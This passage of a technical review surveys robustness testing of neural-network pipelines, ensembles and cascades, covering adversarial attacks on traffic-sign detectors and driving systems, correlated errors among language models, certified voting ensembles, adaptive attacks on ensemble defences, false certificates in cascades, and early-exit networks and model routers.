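| YOLOv2, 25 mph | original | 71.2% | 0% |
| | redesigned | 87.8% | 100% |
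| YOLOv3, 30 mph | original | 53.3% | 0% |
| | redesigned | 70.4% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | original | 41.0% | 0% |
| | redesigned | 62.3% | 100% |

An attack that fooled one detector 71% of the time had no effect on the car, while another that fooled a different detector 62% of the time made the car run every stop sign. The redesigned attacks were weaker at lower speeds, where the car can brake later. At 25 miles per hour, the YOLOv3 attack succeeded in 40% of runs.

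The zeros are uncertain because 30 runs without a violation across the three speeds only rule out rates above about 10%. They also depend on parts of the car other than the detector. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, the original YOLOv5 attack caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs at 35 miles per hour, depending on the tracker's settings. With the same detector, attack and trackers but braking of 6 metres per second squared, there were no violations.

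### Commercial cars that remember signs

Attacks on real products also did worse than component tests suggested. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The average in the original publications was 51.6%.

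The researchers suspect that one major cause is memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they typically remember it until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker must fool the detector at every moment when it could register the sign. To make the car display a sign that isn't there, one success is enough. If an attack works with probability p at each of n independent moments, then

```
hiding a sign:  pⁿ
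faking a sign:  1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%, while a component test would give 50% for both. Because the car's memory makes hiding harder and faking easier, an engineer can't correct component scores with a single discount for "downstream robustness".

Memory may not explain all of the 28 failures. The attackers designed their patterns on public networks, without access to the networks in the cars, and attacks are often less effective on a network they weren't designed on.

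### Detection errors and driving decisions

Without any attacker, most of a detector's mistakes may not matter much for driving. Standard detection scores penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as heavily as a missed car 10 metres ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead estimate how hard the car would have to brake. If the gap is R, the closing speed is v and the reaction time is t, and the other vehicle keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is

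a = v² / (2(R − vt)).

A car closing at 10 metres per second on another car 10 metres ahead, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, must brake at 7.1 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. At 50 metres, it needs only gentle braking, at 1.1 metres per second squared. On two collections of recorded drives, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below the thresholds the researchers had chosen for a critical error. The researchers present the method as a way to screen errors, not as a substitute for testing the whole car.

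Better detection can lead to a worse decision. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector at low and high resolution and passed both results to the same braking controller. In one frame, the high-resolution version found a bus that the other had missed, which a detection test would have counted as an improvement. But the bus was outside the car's path, and the software that estimated its position from the image placed it inside, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily.

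In the main comparison, higher resolution changed the quality of the braking decision in only 273 of 3,376 frames, or 8%. Across several datasets and controllers, 34% to 62% of such changes made the decision worse. On a larger set of 850 scenes, always using high resolution did not reliably improve braking. An ideal selector that used high resolution on at most a fifth of the frames, and only where it helped, would have removed 31% of the braking loss (the study's penalty for braking too little, too much or too erratically). No real car could use that selector, because it needs to know the correct decision in advance.

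These figures come from single decisions with the rest of the scene held fixed. In a longer drive, a brief mistake may be corrected or grow. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested two planners with three detectors in simulated drives of 16 seconds each. Adapting the detectors to the test vehicles improved detection. The PDM-Closed planner then succeeded more often with all three detectors, and Diffusion Planner with two of them. Better detection therefore often does help, at least when the improvement is more than a change of resolution and the test runs long enough for it to affect the outcome.

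In the same experiment, when given perfect object lists, PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of the drives and Diffusion Planner in only 56.8%. Better detection would probably not raise Diffusion Planner's success rate much above that. *MoDitector* (2025), a tool that searches for dangerous driving scenarios caused by one chosen module, also found many faults after the detector, with an average of 75.3 scenarios for prediction and 71.7 for planning, compared with 55.3 for perception. These counts depend on how the tool searches, so they are not accident rates.

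### Tests on a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) make the most direct comparison of component and system results. They collected 72 perturbations, 41 for cameras and 31 for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They applied each one to recorded data and measured how much the output changed. They then injected those that ran fast enough into the live sensors of a Volkswagen Passat, which drove itself at 20 kilometres per hour along a public street with parked cars.

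The car ran two different systems. One was a single network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other was a chain of separate steps, in which software grouped LiDAR points into objects and a planner steered around them. For each system the researchers compared the ranking of perturbations on recorded data with the ranking on the road. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation:

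| System | Measure on recorded data | Correlation with failure rate on the road | Overlap between the five worst on each list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Steering error | 0.56 | None |
| LiDAR | Share of detections lost | 0.40 | 2 of 5 |

Recorded data gave some indication of which perturbations were dangerous, but would have been a poor basis for choosing the worst five because it overstated some dangers and understated others. Randomly thinning the LiDAR points left only 74% of the original detections on average, but the car still completed the route at the highest intensity. Impulse noise left 96% of the detections, but the car failed at all three intensities, twice by collision. For the camera system, simulated raindrops caused a fairly large steering error on recorded images (0.80 on the study's scale) but no failure on the road, while a filter with an error of only 0.10 led to a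 collision near the end of the route.

Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked cars briefly disappeared from the detections in some LiDAR runs. In the runs without a failure, the share of nearby vehicles detected stayed at 94% or more, so an average would hardly show the problem. But a planner that loses an obstacle for a moment may steer towards it. For this system, a component report would be more useful if it gave the largest number of consecutive frames missed at close range along with the average. A report on Jia and colleagues' tracker would need the same figure.

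The camera system had only one network, so its mismatch came from feedback. A steering error on the road moves the car, so the next image is taken from a position that may be unlike anything in the network's training data. A pipeline that controls a vehicle has this feedback loop as well as the links between its parts. Tests on recorded data leave the loop out because a steering error cannot change the next recorded image.

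The study is limited as evidence about pipelines of networks because its LiDAR system found objects by geometric clustering, not with a neural network, and all the tests used one car on one street. The 119 runs covered dozens of perturbations at several intensities, with about one run for each combination. Some of the disagreement between the two rankings could therefore be chance, and repeated runs might have produced higher correlations.

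Even so, the perturbations were useful for training. The researchers retrained the camera network on altered images and tested it on real drives over wet ground, with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, and into low sun. The original network completed one of 12 runs, and the retrained one completed all 12.

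## Ensembles: when several networks vote

A pipeline loses fewer signs in total when both of its networks fail on the same ones. An ensemble usually does worse when its members' failures overlap, because the other members can outvote a mistake only if enough of them are right.

Averaging the members' scores and counting their votes can give different answers. Suppose that three classifiers give a speed sign these probabilities:

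| | "40" | "60" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The members vote two to one for "40", but averaging their outputs gives "60" because one confident member outweighs two less confident ones. An attacker who controls one member's output can therefore overturn the average even when the other two members are right, but can't overturn their vote.

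### How failures overlap

Suppose that each of three members fails on 10% of foggy pictures, and that the vote fails whenever at least two members do. The result depends on how the failures overlap:

| Pattern | Exactly one fails | Exactly two fail | All three fail | Vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 24.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Alone or all together | 15% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
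| Always together | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Always in pairs | 0% | 15% | 0% | 15% |

If three networks each fail on 10% of the pictures and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails on 2.8% of the pictures (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). If the networks always fail together, the vote fails on 10%, the same as a single network. If A and B fail on 5% of the pictures, A and C on another 5%, and B and C on another 5%, each network still fails on only 10%, but the vote fails on 15%. That is the maximum, because the three failure rates add up to 30% and at least two networks must fail for the vote to fail.

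Adding members does not remove failures that have a common cause. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, its error approaches the share of situations in which a member is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that sign classifiers are right 95% of the time in light fog and 40% of the time in thick fog, that 8% of the pictures have thick fog, and that wrong members agree with each other. One classifier fails on 9.4% of pictures. A huge ensemble fails on 8%, because it corrects nearly every error in light fog but gets nearly every picture in thick fog wrong.

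*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) ran one network 50 times with random noise in its layers and had the runs vote. The vote was about 8 points more accurate than a single run under weak attacks, but less accurate under strong ones. The proposed explanation is that most runs were wrong under strong attacks, so the vote overruled the occasional run that was right by chance.

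### Why image classifiers fail together

Ensemble members often train on the same images and have similar architectures, so they can come to rely on the same patterns. An attack on one member then often transfers to the others. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2018) measured this with ensembles of ten CIFAR-10 classifiers. An attack on a single member cut that member's accuracy from 80% to 12%. The same altered images cut the ensemble's accuracy from 84% to 52%, although the attack targeted only that member.

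Those ten classifiers differed only in their random starting weights. When the researchers also varied the architecture slightly, the ensemble's accuracy under this attack stayed at about 53%. When they instead trained each member on a different random resample of the data, it rose to 56%. Both variations were small, so the experiment doesn't show how much very different architectures or data would help.

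Attacks can transfer much more often in one direction than the other. He, Wei and colleagues studied three detectors of attacked images in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). Pictures built to fool a detector by Metzen and colleagues also fooled one by Feinman and colleagues 92% of the time, but the reverse happened only 18% of the time. A tester who tried only the second direction might conclude that the detectors had little in common.

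Different networks also tend to be certified on the same inputs. Mangal and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the randomness of training, and the best of them was correct and certified on 46% of pictures. If three networks at about that level succeeded independently, at least one would succeed on more than 80% of pictures, but in practice at least one did so on only about 55%.

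### Correlated errors in language models

Researchers have measured shared errors in more detail for language models, partly because public leaderboards record every answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by random choice. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. There, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

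*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that a correct answer can win without a majority if the wrong votes are scattered. Two correct votes out of five are enough if the other three all differ, but not if those three agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

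The usual summary of shared error is the correlation ρ between two members' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The mean pairwise correlation between their errors was 0.39. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, while a simulation of independent voters with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

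Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of votes for a panel of k members:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

However many members join, this number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6 here.

Choosing members from different families seems an obvious remedy, but it may achieve little. If two members fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

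For two members that each fail 10% of the time, lowering the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint failure rate only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this same fall when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. They judged claims with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The share of false claims that both members accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of members mattered much more than the choice of families.

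Some pairs of models appear to err independently, but a low correlation on one task is not a safe basis for assuming independence on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated from a target on 62 tasks, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model, whereas the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The two papers used different measures and may have tested different model versions.

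### Vote margin, tolerance and diversity

The vote margin is the number of votes for the winner minus the number for the runner-up. If nine classifiers split 7 to 2, the margin is 5. Each member that switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces it by 2, so the result survives two switches but not three. The margin doesn't show how easily members switch, or whether one perturbation would switch several. Even a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while equally accurate independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

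Tolerance to failed members is the number of members that can fail without changing the result. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if an ensemble has an odd number of members and more than half of them each give the same verdict for every allowed perturbation, the vote does too. An ensemble of nine can therefore tolerate four failures of any kind. This guarantee is useful for faults that strike members one at a time, such as a damaged memory chip. For fog or an attack, the guarantee depends on an assumption about how many members fail together, and the tolerance figure provides no evidence for that assumption.

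Diversity measures describe how differently the members fail. They include the correlation ρ and the double-fault rate, which is the share of inputs on which both members of a pair fail. A low correlation does not mean the members are accurate, since classifiers that guess at random have uncorrelated errors. The double-fault rate reflects accuracy, but it covers only two members at a time. In the table of failure patterns, "alone or all together" and "always in pairs" have identical pairwise figures: every pair fails together on 5% of pictures, and ρ is 0.44. Yet the vote fails on 5% of pictures in the first case and 15% in the second. The effective number of votes has the same defect, because it depends only on ρ.

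Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proposes reporting how often every member of an ensemble fails on the same input. Any system that returns one of its members' answers must fail on those inputs, whether it votes or picks a member for each question. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. The 5.2% estimate is imprecise because there were so few joint failures, but its 95% confidence interval (3.0% to 8.1%) lies above the prediction.

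The joint failure rate sets an upper limit on a vote's accuracy, but a vote may fall well short of it, as the Colombian law results show. Averaging the classifiers' probabilities can even exceed that limit. Suppose the correct label is "50". If one classifier gives "40", "50" and "60" the probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, neither picks "50" but their average does.

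All these measures also depend on the test inputs, since members that fail on different clear pictures may fail on the same foggy ones.

### Certificates for averages and votes

An averaged ensemble amounts to one large network, so a checker for single networks can certify it, but the ensemble's size makes this difficult. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) note that an ensemble of k members is about k times as large as one member, and that the computation needed for verification can grow exponentially with size.

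A voting ensemble can reuse its members' certificates. Mangal and colleagues certify the winner if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

A certified vote can't change within the radius ε, so the winner keeps at least its certified votes. In the worst case, every uncertified vote moves to the same rival. If the winner is still ahead after that, no allowed perturbation can change the result. The members' certificates must be sound and use the same ε and distance measure.

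Suppose that five classifiers vote 4 to 1 for "40", and the vote for "60" is certified:

| Certified "40" | Uncertified "40" | Certified "60" | Test | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 > 1 + 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 > 2 + 1 fails | No |

The ordinary vote margin is 3 in both cases. Subtracting the right side of the rule from the left gives the certified vote margin, which is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. This margin may understate the ensemble's robustness, because the uncertified members might also be robust, or their votes might move to different rivals.

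Voting can raise certified robust accuracy well above that of any member. In an example by Mangal and colleagues, three members are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 pictures:

```
pictures      1–25   26–50   51–75   76–100
member A      yes    yes     –       –
member B      –      yes     yes     –
member C      yes    –       yes     –
two or more   yes    yes     yes     –
```

For each of the first 75 pictures, two members have certificates for the right answer and outweigh whatever the third does, so the ensemble reaches 75%. This reverses the pattern of failure in pairs, since exactly two members succeed on each of these pictures and a third success would add nothing. Other patterns give much lower results. Three members at 50% give an ensemble at 50% if they are identical or independent, and as low as 25% if, on every picture, either one member succeeds or all three do.

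On real data, Mangal and colleagues found no gain. These are the certified robust accuracies for a small CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 2 steps:

| Members | Best member | Equal votes | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, trained in sequence for a cascade | 46.4% | 18.6% | 46.4% |
| Three, trained separately on all the data | 46.4% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

In the first group, too few pictures had certificates from more than one member, because the developers had trained each later member only on pictures that the earlier ones could not certify. The program that learned the weights gave 99.5% of the vote to the first member, so the ensemble was in effect a single network. In the second group, the members' certificates overlapped too much. Across 23 combinations of data, network and limit, equal voting always had a lower certified robust accuracy than the best member, and learned weights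 never had a higher one.

The members' low accuracy also limited the possible gain. Three independent members at 46% would produce an ensemble at about 45%, because voting lowers accuracy when members are wrong more often than right. Three independent members at 66%, the level of Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network, would reach 73%. More accurate networks may therefore benefit from voting where these did not, if their developers can also make them sufficiently different.

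### Selecting members with a checker

Amir and colleagues use a checker to find networks that fail on different inputs. They start from "agreement points", pictures that all the candidate networks classify correctly. The checker joins each pair of networks into one with a shared input, then searches around each agreement point for a picture within ε of it that both networks misclassify. The pair's mutual error score is the share of agreement points for which such a picture exists. A network's uniqueness score is 1 minus its average mutual error score with the other members.

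The researchers trained ten networks, picked five arbitrarily as the first ensemble, and used 200 agreement points. They then replaced a member that had a low uniqueness score with the highest-scoring spare network if the spare scored better, and repeated this until no swap helped. Five members form ten pairs, so scoring the first ensemble takes 2,000 queries on networks twice the size of a member. Certifying the whole ensemble at the same points would take 200 queries, but on a network five times the size of a member, which can take far more computation.

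In experiments with pictures of digits and clothing, the swaps improved the ensemble's robust accuracy. The checker searches for attacks that transfer between two members, so its scores are better evidence of diversity than errors on ordinary pictures. But the scores cover only pairs, and a five-member vote may survive two failures. They also don't certify the final ensemble, which still needs its own evaluation.

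### Ensemble defences and adaptive attacks

In 2017, several researchers hoped that combining weak defences would produce a strong one, because a perturbation that fooled one might not fool the others. Warren He and colleagues tested this on three combinations, using attacks that accounted for every defence in each.

One combination, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the picture as attacked if the outputs differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling attacked digits from ordinary ones. Warren He and colleagues evaded it on every picture they attacked. They also fooled an ensemble of specialist classifiers on every picture, though the changes had to be 81% larger than for a single network. Combining three separate detectors raised the average change needed on CIFAR-10 only from 0.11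 to 0.18 in straight-line distance, which was still imperceptible.

Strauss and colleagues proposed plain ensembles as a standalone defence. When an eight-step attack followed the average gradient of all ten members, the CIFAR-10 ensemble kept 68% accuracy, compared with 52% when the attack followed one member's gradient. This is a warning sign, because an attack with more information should do at least as well. The researchers suggested that the members' gradients pointed in different directions and counteracted each other. If so, the 68% would reflect a weakness in the attack, and the ensemble's true robust accuracy could be no higher than 52%.

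Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke three newer ensembles, all of which had passed peer review at major conferences:

| Defence | How the members differ | Developers' figure | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Each learns a different division of the classes into two groups | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Training rewards different scores for the wrong classes | 48% | 0% |
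| EMPIR | Each uses a different numerical precision | 13.5%, at a larger limit | 1.5% |

The limit was about 8 steps on CIFAR-10 for the first and last, and 2.5 steps for ensemble diversity. Simple methods were enough to break the diversity defence. Tripling the step size of the developers' own attack cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running it for 250 iterations instead of 10 cut accuracy to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points and adding a different type of attack removed the remaining accuracy. For the error-correcting codes, the main obstacle was a series of numerically unstable operations in the code that merged the members' outputs, and the attackers left those operations out.

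Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences in their study, including these three. All but one team replied, and those that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the evaluations had been too weak to support the claims, not that the underlying ideas were worthless. Three years later, in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) still described most ensemble defences as vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They found that redesigned error-correcting ensembles resisted such attacks better than ordinary ensembles, and that training on attacked pictures improved them further.

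Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan revived the idea in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) with a defence that builds an ensemble inside one network. It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, takes predictions from many of the network's layers, and merges them with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer or class. They reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

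Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that CrossMax and the random noise masked the gradients. They attacked a copy of the network that used a plain average in place of CrossMax, averaged the gradient over many random runs, and applied the resulting pictures to the real defence. The limit was 8 steps:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
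|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The first version of this evaluation, which reported accuracy near zero, contained an error. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that each round of the attack measured its limit from the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the change could reach 160 steps after 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published the corrected figures in the table together with results from a second team.

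Fort maintained that the defence had meaningful robustness. With a stronger version of the network and a correctly limited attack, the preliminary accuracy on CIFAR-100 was above 20%. Both this figure and the 13.6% are far below the original 48%. They don't contradict each other, because the networks differ and Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test pictures. Fort also argued that some successful attacks change what a picture shows. At a lecture, an audience choosing from a short list of classes saw an attacked picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain, just as the network did. If this is common, a test with a fixed limit of 8 steps counts some reasonable answers as failures, but two pictures are too few to show how common it is.

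Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked pictures to disk and run the original defence on them in a separate program. That program can also measure how far each picture is from its unattacked original, which would have exposed the error in the first version.

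## Cascades: when one network decides whether another is used

A voting ensemble runs every member on every picture, while a cascade saves computing time by running the next member only when needed. The cascade's answer therefore depends on which member supplies it, and a small perturbation can change which member that is, even if every member's own answer stays the same.

A cascade of certified classifiers returns the first answer that has a certificate and passes that certificate on as its own. If no answer has a certificate, it returns the last member's answer. Mangal and colleagues prove that such a cascade can issue false certificates even when its members' certificates all come from sound checkers and are therefore true.

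### A false certificate from two sound members

Suppose the input is a single number x and the radius ε is 1. Member A outputs "red" when x is below 1.5 and "blue" otherwise, and has a certificate wherever x is more than 1 away from 1.5. Member B outputs "blue" for every input, so it has a certificate everywhere.

| Input | Member A | Member B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | red, no certificate | blue, certificate | blue, certificate |
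| x = 0.2 | red, certificate | blue, certificate | red, certificate |

The certificate at x = 1 means that no input within a distance of 1 gets a different answer. But the cascade outputs "red" at 0.2, which is only 0.8 away. A member's certificate covers only that member's answer, not the cascade's choice of member. B's certificate is still true, since B also outputs "blue" at 0.2, but the cascade doesn't use B there.

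The same thing can happen when the first member supplies the certificate. At x = 0 the cascade certifies A's "red", but at 0.6 A has no certificate, so the cascade uses B and outputs "blue". This cascade certifies every input, and all its certificates from −0.5 up to 1.5 are false.

A stricter rule would be sound. It would certify the cascade at x only if all members output the same label at x and the last member has a certificate there. At any input within ε of x, the cascade uses either a member with a certificate at that input or the last member by default. In the first case, the certificate also covers x, so the member outputs the same label at both inputs, and this is the label all members output at x. In the second case, the last member's certificate at x guarantees the same label. In the example, this rule certifies exactly the inputs from 1.5 upwards. However, it requires running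 every member, as the voting certificate does, so the cascade no longer saves time.

### Attacks on certified cascades

Mangal and colleagues tested 15 cascades that Eric Wong and colleagues had built in 2018, with two to seven networks each. Some classify CIFAR-10 pictures and the others classify MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attack looks near each picture for an input at which the cascade switches to a member with a different answer. These are six of the results, with the MNIST limits on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

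| Cascade and limit | Claimed certified robust accuracy | Certificates shown to be false | Accuracy after the attack | Best member's certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% | 95.54% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 65.50% | 85.27% | 9.65% | 58.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ₂, 1.58 | 74.66% | 40.93% | 45.73% | 43.34% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2 steps | 56.65% | 11.51% | 50.13% | 46.43% |
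| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8 steps | 20.83% | 17.67% | 17.15% | 16.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 36/255 | 58.72% | 2.70% | 57.17% | 50.26% |

In the first row, the cascade appeared to be slightly more robust than its best member, but the attack left it with 11% accuracy. Across all 15 cascades, the attack disproved 41% to 89% of the certificates for correctly classified MNIST images and 3% to 18% for CIFAR-10. These are minimum rates, because a stronger attack could disprove more. The researchers mostly used a faster approximation of their attack. In one comparison, the full version cut an MNIST cascade's accuracy to 4.9%, compared with 7.7% for the approximation, but took about 70 times as long.

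The paper's results do not support its further claim that a cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always lower" than the best member's certified robust accuracy. It is lower for only 7 of the 15 cascades, all seven on MNIST, and in one case the difference is 0.06 percentage points. Those seven cascades are less robust than their best members, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound. The other eight comparisons are inconclusive. On CIFAR-10 the cascades may well be more robust than their best members, but their certificates cannot establish this.

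Some cascades also lost accuracy on unaltered pictures. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, the best member of one cascade classified 88.8% correctly, while the cascade itself classified only 65.5% correctly. This is probably because the first network's correct but uncertified answers don't count, and the later networks had trained only on pictures that the earlier ones could not certify.

### Several checkers for one classifier

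Stopping at the first certificate is safe if all the certificates concern the same classifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026) applies a cascade of checkers to one classifier, starting with the checker that needs the least computation. The classifier's answer doesn't depend on which checker succeeds, so the result is sound if every checker is sound. The cascade certifies every picture that at least one checker can certify, so it certifies at least as many as the best checker alone.

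The saving depends on how many pictures each checker leaves for the next. Suppose that three checkers take 1, 2 and 4 minutes per picture, and that the first two each settle 40% of the pictures. The average time is

1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 3 minutes,

compared with 4 minutes for the slowest checker alone. If the cheap checkers settled nothing, the cascade would take 7 minutes.

Maleki and colleagues tested two small MNIST networks with a limit of 0.1. The fast checker certified 42% of pictures for the first network and 82% for the second, which was trained with the same kind of bound. The slow checker certified 88% for both but took 329 minutes per picture. The cascade also certified 88%, in 191 minutes for the first network and 59 for the second. Shortcuts within the slow checker reduced these times to 111 and 35 minutes. For the second network, an ordinary attack succeeded on the remaining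 12% of pictures, so its robust accuracy on this test is exactly 88%.

These times are much longer than the limit of 1,000 seconds per picture in Kaulen's CIFAR-10 tests, so the relative savings may not hold for faster checkers. Adding checkers also adds risk, because a single unsound checker can put a false certificate into the combined result.

### Confidence thresholds

Most cascades outside research on certificates accept an answer when a confidence score is high enough. An evaluator can measure their accuracy, their cost, and the share p of inputs that the first network passes on. With two networks that cost c₁ and c₂ per input, the average cost is

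c₁ + p × c₂.

Suppose a small speed-sign classifier takes 1 millisecond per sign and a large one takes 10. If the small one sends 20% of signs to the large one in clear weather, the average time is 3 milliseconds. If fog lowers its confidence and it sends 60%, the average rises to 7. Accuracy might hardly change, so the cascade would pass a test based on performance drop, but the vehicle's computer might no longer keep up. If the small classifier is instead confident and wrong in fog, the average time stays at 3 milliseconds and accuracy falls. A robustness test of a cascade therefore has to report both processing time and accuracy under each perturbation.

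Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, trained a separate gate network for each of three road-sign classifiers. The gate estimates whether its classifier will be right and passes the picture on unless the estimate is above 0.9. If all three gates pass, the system gives no answer and can trigger a safety measure, such as slowing down. The results on 12,630 German road signs were:

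| System | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Cascade | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Cascade, forced to answer | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

Most of the drop in wrong answers comes from the option not to answer. That option is useful in a vehicle with a safe fallback, but a report that gave only the 7.9% would leave out how often the system doesn't answer. The researchers tested no altered pictures. In fog, the gate receives the same degraded picture as the classifier, and if both fail together, the gate may accept wrong answers that it would have rejected in clear weather.

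### Early exits

An early-exit network is a cascade within a single network. It has additional outputs at intermediate layers, and an input exits at the first one where confidence is high enough. *SAFE-KD* (2026) tested such a network on CIFAR-10 images with moderate corruption. The mean corruption error was 30.2 at the first exit and 20.9 at the last. Corruption lowered confidence, so the thresholds sent more of the corrupted images to the deeper, more robust layers. In this case the cascade kept its accuracy by using more computation.

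This depends on confidence falling when accuracy does. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, point out that a network can be overconfident in a wrong class and that a threshold set on fixed validation data may not suit the data in deployment. Their method adjusts the threshold during use, without labelled data. *SAFE-KD* sets its thresholds with a statistical procedure that limits the risk of error. On ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures, its measured risk was 4.8%, under the 5% target, whereas a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 gave 6.8%. But the guarantee assumes that new pictures come from the same source as those used to set the thresholds, so it doesn't cover foggy pictures.

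A computing budget that is ample for familiar inputs can also be too small for unfamiliar ones. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), a network trained on photographs had these accuracies when limited to a share of its full computation:

| Test pictures | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 58.2% | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Clip art | 18.2% | 28.9% | 36.0% |

Going from 50% to 75% of the computation adds less than 3 points of accuracy on photographs but 7 on clip art. An engineer who chose the budget from the photograph results would stop at about half and miss the larger gain on clip art.

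### Routers between language models

A router chooses which language model will answer a query, usually from the query alone. A cascade can evaluate the small model's answer before deciding whether to call the large one.

In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 routers on 8,400 queries. They measured accuracy, cost, delay, how often the router picks the cheapest model that answers correctly, and robustness. They defined robustness as the share of queries for which the router chooses the same model after the query is changed by typing errors, synonyms, grammatical changes or paraphrasing. They found robustness "uniformly low" among commercial routers and several academic ones. RouteLLM ranked first on this measure, but it chooses between only two models, which makes it easier to pick the same one again.

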